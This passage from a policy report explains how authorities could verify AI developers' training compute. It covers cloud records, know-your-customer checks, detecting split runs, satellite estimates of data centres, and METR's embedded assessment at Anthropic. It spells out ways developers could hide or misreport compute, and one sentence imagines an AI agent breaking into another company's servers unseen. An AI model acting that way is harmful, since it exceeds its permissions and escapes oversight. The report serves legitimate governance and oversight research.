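| Individual machines | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Partly, probably by making the work slower |
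| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Not applicable |

These records do not show what a customer was computing, but Heim and colleagues think providers could usually recognise a large training run. It would keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, produce distinctive traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet.

The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at MIT was 95% accurate at telling AI jobs apart across ten model designs. However, researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider hosted 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were frontier training runs, software that was wrong 5% of the time would catch nine or ten of the runs but also flag about 50 other jobs, so roughly five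 out of six alarms would be false.

Training may also become harder to recognise. Erben and colleagues point out that newer training methods rely heavily on the kind of computation a model does to answer users. A training run that spent most of its compute generating practice answers could look like a chatbot serving many users, except that few of the answers would leave the data centre.

### Know your customer

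Banks must find out who their customers are, keep records about them and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States impose a similar know-your-customer (KYC) duty on companies that provide large amounts of compute.

The duty would apply to customers above a compute threshold, which the government might initially set at the amount used to train GPT-4. A provider would collect the customer's registration details and the names of its directors and ultimate owners, then check them against government registries. It would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet any of it. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it would only serve users.

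The provider would report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government. The profile might include unclear funding, links to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the most advanced models usually need.

A provider cannot always know in advance that a customer will cross the threshold. But anyone who wants thousands of chips generally has to book them and negotiate with sales staff, so the provider would usually have time to make its checks. For customers who buy compute gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before the provider had checked its identity, the provider would cut off access.

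Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A KYC scheme for frontier AI should cost far less because it would cover only a few very large customers.

Heim and colleagues, who include both people who wrote the KYC proposal, describe four roles for cloud providers. As securers, providers protect data centres and networks to prevent model theft. As record keepers, they retain information that an authority may need later, such as after an incident. As verifiers, they compare a customer's account of its work with what the machines are doing. As enforcers, they withhold compute from customers that break the rules.

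Cloud providers could enforce notification rules as well as keep records. If they refused to start a large run until the developer proved it had notified the government, a developer that rented its chips couldn't forget to file. The government would also learn of the run before it began, which the EU's two-week deadline does not guarantee.

### What the United States requires

A rule proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report transactions that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. This duty would have depended on what the provider knew, but "knowledge" included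 awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have avoided reporting by deliberately not looking.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the department's know-your-customer rule for cloud providers as proposed but not finalised. The department had based it partly on President Biden's AI order, which President Trump later revoked. Even if finalised, the rule would have done little for monitoring, because it excluded American customers, who include most of the leading developers that rent from American providers.

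Since then, the government has focused on preventing Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate remote access to chips. The bureau had not treated such access as an export. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In late June, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

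Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would make reporting easier for willing providers, but one that feared losing a large customer could still choose not to report.

BIS acted before the Senate did. In January, it made KYC checks on remote users a condition of a licence to export certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). A much broader rule followed in November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm says the rule took effect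 on 19 November, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions through data centres in third countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data centre business in Singapore, is suspected of helping companies do this.

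To comply with the rule, a data centre operator will have to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, which is the first step in Egan and Heim's scheme. But the rule concerns who may use the chips, so it would give an operator that turned away every Chinese customer no reason to tell anyone what its other customers were training.

### Checking a declaration against the bill

Suppose that a developer tells the EU's AI Office that its new model took $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, just below the threshold for systemic risk. Its cloud provider's records show that it rented 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have performed

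$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The declared run accounts for only about 14% of that total and would have taken the cluster 13 days. An official could reasonably ask how the chips were used during the other 77 days.

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting. The provider could replace the assumed 40% utilisation with a figure based on measurements from the chips themselves or, less precisely, on their power draw. The discrepancy is too large for the assumption to explain, however, because even at 20% utilisation the cluster could have done more than three times the declared amount of work.

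The declaration could be true despite the discrepancy, because the total is only an upper bound on any single training run. The developer may have used the same chips for experiments or to serve customers. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training the final version. Four times the declared figure is $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would leave $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of the total unexplained.

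The provider's other records could help test the developer's explanation. If the chips had been answering customers' questions, a lot of data should have passed between the cluster and the internet. Experiments would probably show up as many separate jobs on parts of the cluster. If all 20,000 chips had worked together for two months with almost no outside traffic, neither explanation would be very convincing.

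Billing records are better evidence that a developer stayed below a compute threshold than that it crossed one. A customer that rented 1,000 of these chips for 90 days could have performed at most $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP at full speed, so it could not have crossed the EU's threshold on that cluster. An authority could rule out most customers in this way without learning anything about their work. It could also spot a developer that had exaggerated a training run to impress investors. But both conclusions assume that the developer did not rent chips anywhere else.

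### Splitting a run

A developer could train a model with one provider, save the partly trained weights and continue training with another. Hiding a run of $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP this way would take seven stages of about $8.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, each below the EU's threshold. The developer could also use several accounts with the same provider, or train on several clusters at once and have them exchange updates.

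Splitting a training run between cloud providers does not remove the developer's duty to declare it, because the EU counts cumulative compute, but no single provider would have evidence that the developer had crossed the threshold. Similarly, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some people divided large sums between accounts or days to avoid being reported. Congress made this practice, known as "structuring", a crime.

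In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers could probably detect split training runs if they pooled their records. Each provider would first flag any job that might be training because it exceeded a limit on total compute, speed or bandwidth between machines. For a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, they suggest flagging jobs from $10^{24}$ FLOP to catch the pieces of larger runs.

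The providers or a central body would then add together each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed was too high, someone would inspect the customer. A developer could disguise its work by adding fake internet traffic, but it would still have to do the computation it needed.

The speed limit is there to catch a customer before it finishes. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP over three years, the limit would be

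$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.5 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second},$$

or roughly 2,600 of the chips in the earlier example. With the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$, the limit would be only about 260 chips, which many companies with no frontier ambitions could rent. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect few companies to be large enough to trigger one. That seems reasonable at $10^{26}$ FLOP but much less so at $10^{25}$.

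The paper's argument assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run, and that those providers identify their customers, record the necessary measurements and share reports on large jobs with one another or a central body. It also assumes that the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that took much longer would be out of date. The paper includes no field trial, so nobody yet knows how many split runs the method would miss or how many innocent customers it would flag.

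Customer identity is probably the method's weakest point. The method adds up jobs by customer, so a developer that rented chips through two apparently unrelated companies would look like two smaller customers. Pooling therefore works only if the know-your-customer (KYC) checks find the companies' real owner, and identity is the information that customers can falsify most easily.

Cloud providers compete with one another, so US antitrust law may limit what information they can share. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this. They note that US agencies have already said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Providers could also report separately to an authority, which would add up their figures without showing any company its competitors' customer lists.

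Seferis and Fist write that a developer could defeat the method by training parts of a model almost independently and combining them at the end. The experiments they cite reduced communication between sites about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on 32 chips. They argue that a frontier run would exchange a noticeable amount of data even after a thousandfold reduction.

### How independent the records are

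Google and Meta own much of their compute, so each would both keep the records and file the declaration. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to in-house computing as well, so that a developer could not avoid them by using its own compute. This would give an authority more detail to examine and make false figures harder to keep consistent, but the records would still be self-reports.

Other developers rent from companies that have a stake in their success. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. A provider that has invested in a developer would lose money if its report led an authority to delay the developer's next model. A provider that hasn't invested may also be reluctant to upset a large customer. Anthropic's spending commitments, for example, are so large that no supplier would want to lose its part of them.

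A cloud provider friendly to a developer would find some records much harder to falsify than others. The provider records the rent for its chips as revenue, the developer records it as a cost, and both companies must satisfy auditors and tax authorities. To hide the rental of 10,000 chips, they would have to falsify both sets of accounts or disguise the payment as something else. A provider that did not want to know what the chips were used for could more easily decide that a suspicious pattern of use was probably just a large experiment. An authority should therefore ask for the number of chips, the hours and the dates, and rely less on the provider's opinion of what the customer was doing.

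Someone would also have to check the cloud providers. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp increase in reports. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for cloud providers that deliberately break the rules, and suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers.

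No single government could collect all the records. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run at the time, though only a minority of them contained AI chips. European countries had about a quarter of all data centres, so the EU would have no direct authority over most of the rest. The United States could obtain more of the records because American companies own most of the large sites, including many abroad, but it has less power over foreign providers. Strict rules in one country could also drive customers to another, and Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it.

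A developer might split a run of $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP evenly between an American provider and a Japanese one. Each provider would record $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and neither government could tell from its own provider's records that the run had crossed the EU's threshold. A shared pool could reveal this, but only if each government forwarded its provider's records as well as the developer's declaration, identified the customer in the same way as the other, and included jobs that looked too small to matter.

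## Estimating training compute from outside the company

An authority that cannot get a cloud provider's records, or does not trust them, can try to estimate a developer's compute from other evidence. It can compare the developer's figures with each other, infer compute from a model's test scores, count cooling fans in satellite images, or add up chip sales and rental contracts. Much of the published work of this kind comes from the research group Epoch AI, which also publishes its margins of error.

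### Comparing a developer's own figures

Erben and colleagues would first compare the two estimates they want developers to report. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, they would treat only a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. For smaller gaps, an official could ask for the inputs to each calculation.

One innocent cause of a gap is the number format. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so an H100's peak speed is about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit ones. If a chip trains a model in one format while answering requests in another, its utilisation readings do not distinguish between the two jobs. In that case, Erben and colleagues propose that the developer assume the less precise format throughout, which may overstate the total.

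The comparison can expose a careless lie, but not a consistent one. Take the earlier example of a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens by 16,384 H100s in 64 days. Its true total is $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Suppose the developer declares a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the days:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.75 \times 10^{12}) = 9.0 \times 10^{24}$$

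$$16{,}384 \times (16 \times 86{,}400) \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 9.1 \times 10^{24}$$

The two results agree almost perfectly, and both are below the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not detect fraudulent reporting of this kind.

They suggest adding a third estimate, based on the electricity used during training. At about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the real run would have used 33 gigawatt-hours and the declared one only 8. The developer could understate its energy use to match, but it could not easily change the electricity company's bill. It would have to claim that the other 25 gigawatt-hours were used for experiments or for serving customers, which an official could not refute from the bill alone.

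### Estimating a single model

When a developer publishes enough detail, outsiders can apply the same formulas. OpenAI reported that training ImageGPT, an early image model, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single chip of a known type. Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and arrives at $8.1 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The most important input to this calculation is the chip time, which OpenAI reported itself.

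Leading developers now publish much less, so Epoch AI often has to infer their models' training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute among models whose training compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests.

Epoch AI checked this method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest. Four of the results were:

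| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from test scores (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen-2 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama-3 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.5 times too low |

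The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. A smaller error than that average put Qwen-2.5 72B on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. A developer that declared a quarter of its real compute might escape suspicion, because a fourfold gap is within the method's normal range of error.

The method can also make an honest developer appear to underreport its compute. Training becomes more efficient every year, so a new model can match the scores of an older one that took far more compute. Epoch AI therefore did not use test scores to estimate the compute behind Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the models that were estimated this way. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which get better scores by doing more computation for each answer. For those it could say only that the developer had enough hardware for a large run and had probably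 built on a large earlier model.

GPT-5 shows how little outsiders may be able to establish about a model's training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less compute than its predecessor, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Every earlier model in the series had used more than the one before it. The main reason for the change was that new post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

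Turning that ranking into a FLOP count requires an estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts that model's cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and its training time at 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation, that gives between $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and $5.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. GPT-5's training could then have used anywhere from about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a tenth of the lower figure, to slightly less than $5.7 \times 10^{26}$. Combining extremes exaggerates the uncertainty, but the middle of the range is close to California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, so even a much narrower estimate might not show whether GPT-5 exceeded it.

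Epoch AI's own estimates for GPT-4.5 also disagree. Its list of models above the EU's threshold gives $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, apparently based on test scores. That is about half the lowest figure that the cluster estimate implies, and only the cluster estimate puts GPT-4.5 above California's threshold. Estimates of xAI's largest run have differed even more. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people put it at $10^{27}$ FLOP and others at about $10^{26}$, and treats the higher figure as dubious.

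### Counting fans from orbit

Data centres are easier to estimate than models because much of their equipment is outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They recognise an AI data centre by its combination of external cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then estimates the number of chips in two steps:

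$$\text{computing power (watts)} = \frac{\text{units} \times \text{heat removed per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{power per chip}}$$

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and the other equipment around it.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out at about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was less than 1% too low.

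Omaha was an unusually good result. Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of other available figures, such as those based on a known number of chips. Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit those same cases, so the model may do worse on new sites. Its own analysis suggests an estimate of computing power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. In principle, cooling capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, because the same equipment can run at different settings.

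Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but a developer that wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to use it anyway.

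Air pollution permits help researchers estimate a data centre's power capacity. Most data centres need these permits for their diesel backup generators, and the permits list how many generators there are and how much power each can supply. But companies do not always build what they planned, and the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they would need to run at full capacity. Researchers therefore compare several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

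The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one way to verify future AI agreements, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough on their own. The study drew on Epoch AI's project, so it does not test the method independently.

Even a perfect estimate of the compute at one site leaves two gaps. First, coverage is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database contained about 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Second, researchers often do not know who uses a site, or how much of it. For example, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese data centre that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses, with the equivalent of about 123,000 H100s.

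### Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia

In the United States, outsiders can check satellite images against permits and stock-market filings, but in China there is much less to check them against. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated the capacity of one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. To find out which were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that moving fans leave in satellite images. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation.

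Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lowers its estimate of the site's capacity to account for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding development area. That leaves about 170 megawatts in the three working buildings. The researchers could not see the chips, so they inferred which types were installed from estimates of what Huawei had been selling four months before each building opened. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 76% as much work as an H100, which makes the whole site equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

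The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the top is almost four times the bottom. Nobody has published an actual chip count to compare it with. Cottier and Bye checked that the result was plausible and found that the site would have used about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March, but that check relies on another estimate.

The interval is still narrow enough to answer some questions. SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as the central estimate for Horinger, and about eight times as much as the top of the interval. A government that feared a secret Chinese lead in data centres could learn something from this comparison, but only about one site.

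The same interval cannot be used to tell whether anyone has trained a frontier model at Horinger. If all the chips worked together at 40% utilisation, they would reach the EU's threshold in two days at the top of the interval and eight days at the bottom, so the site clearly could host a reportable run. But it probably serves many different customers, and the fans run the same way whichever customer is using the chips.

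### Adding up a company's chips

A developer may use dozens of sites, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates total computing power for each of five companies. The table gives its figures for the end of 2025 in millions of H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power as a company's mix of chips.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
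|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own statement of its power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimates of Google's chips and of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimates of Meta's chips and of the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements and satellite images |

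Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to chips by assuming that OpenAI bought computing power from the same mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. It allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI would have fewer chips.

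Epoch AI then made a second estimate by dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, by typical rental prices. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, only 6% below the first estimate. The methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power. This is a version of Erben and colleagues' comparison applied to a whole company, and it has the same weakness if the spending and power figures both originally came from OpenAI.

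The evidence on Anthropic came from a memo by OpenAI, a competitor. It put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, or OpenAI's figure may have been wrong. Satellite images provide some independent support for the figure. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Anthropic rented many other chips as well, so a total equivalent to more than a million H100s is plausible.

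For Google and Meta, the hard part is estimating what share of the company's chips its AI laboratory uses. Google said that about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business in 2025, but the cloud business also runs DeepMind's models for corporate customers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share at roughly one third to two thirds, which it says involves "significant guesswork". Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users, and does not publish the split.

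Chip sellers' filings are more independent, but they are rarely specific enough to estimate training compute. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not state the amount in the filing.

A developer's filings can reveal what it spends, but estimating its number of chips from that spending requires a price. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent about 2.3 million. But under a deal that began in October, Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for what Epoch AI believes is the equivalent of 280,000 H100s, or about $4.50 an hour for each.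 At that price, Anthropic's money would rent only about 1 million. Even an audited spending figure can therefore leave the number of chips uncertain by more than a factor of two.

### From a company's total to one training run

These totals put an upper limit on the compute a company could have used, but for the largest developers that limit is very high. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 1.74 million H100s could perform about $5.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which is 54 times California's threshold and 540 times the EU's. Knowing the exact number of chips would hardly help an official estimate the size of OpenAI's latest run.

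A developer's largest training run may use only a small part of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments. Its estimates of GPT-4.5's cluster, training time and rental price imply that the final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of that budget. A developer's total compute can also grow while its largest run shrinks. OpenAI's research computing budget was expected to grow to about $9 billion in 2025, when it released GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

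The error in an estimate of a company's total can also conceal a large amount of compute. If OpenAI had declared 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 when it had 1.8 million, Epoch AI's estimate would not have contradicted the declaration, because both figures are well inside its interval. The undeclared 400,000 could have performed $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a dozen runs at California's threshold. A declaration of only 400,000, however, would have been less than a third of the bottom of the interval, and OpenAI would have had to explain the large discrepancy.

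### Estimates close to a threshold

An estimate can show that a run crossed a threshold only if its whole error range is above that threshold. Epoch AI sorts its model estimates into three classes, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. The table shows which estimates would leave an official unable to say whether a model had crossed the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

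| Type of estimate | Possible error | Estimates that settle nothing (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's two figures, honestly reported | 2 times | $5 \times 10^{24}$ to $2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Epoch AI's "Confident" | 3 times | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ to $3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Test scores | 5 times | $2 \times 10^{24}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Epoch AI's "Likely" | 10 times | $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ |
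| Epoch AI's "Speculative" | 31 times | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ to $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about twice the EU's threshold, but labels this estimate "Speculative" because the figure relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated to be above the threshold and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not confidently rule out.

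An authority could not fairly fine a developer based on such an estimate. It could use one to decide whom to question, because the AI Office can demand technical documentation without first proving that a model crossed the threshold. The uncertainty would also matter less if lawmakers set a lower threshold for declarations than for safety duties, because a developer whose model was near the higher threshold would already have to file a declaration.

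Governments could use records that Epoch AI does not have to make estimates for sites and companies more accurate. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring chip sellers to disclose large sales, so that estimates could rely on invoices instead of guesses about chip types. This would also reduce the dependence on voluntary statements, which a developer can stop making as soon as an authority begins to use them against it. But neither invoices nor cooling fans reveal anything about incidents. A chip draws the same power whether the agent running on it is following its instructions or breaking into another company's servers.

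## Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers inside the company

Someone with access to a developer's internal records can read the plan for a training run, follow an agent's actions step by step, and compare a report with the data behind it, none of which is possible with satellite images or invoices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

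An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside an AI company with its agreement. An auditor checks a company's statements against a fixed standard, usually because a law requires it. A whistleblower is an insider who reveals something the company has kept secret.

| Role | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Donors or the company | The company | The evaluator, after the company's redactions |
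| Auditor | Usually the company | The company, under a legal duty | Whoever the law names |
| Whistleblower | The company, as employer | Nobody, since access comes with the job | The whistleblower, within legal limits |

Illinois will eventually require audits of frontier developers. Until then, most checks inside the companies depend on evaluators the companies invite and employees who choose to speak out.

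### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress by AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.

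METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was selective because it matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

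METR reached its own estimate after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

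Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the scores alone were not enough to establish whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two. METR also based its judgement on evidence that the public cannot see.

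Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

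Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also cancelled part of the assessment midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but had not yet reached any conclusion. A monitoring system would need very similar information about how developers use their chips, and Anthropic's decision prevented the only outsiders in a position to verify it from doing so.

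METR analysed scores that Anthropic had recorded for the unreleased models. It did not test the models itself, and had not asked to. Much of the assessment therefore compared one set of company records with another. Even so, a company would find it harder to keep a lie consistent across benchmarks, compute logs and 15 interviews than in a single declaration.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR may not have prompted the statement, because Anthropic had already written in an earlier version of the filing that it might meet the threshold "imminently".

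An earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler error in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The report cited a staff survey as evidence that Anthropic's models could not automate research, but the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, but judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. An authority that received only the report could not have noticed the miscounted answer.

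### What evaluators may see and publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team lasting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions.

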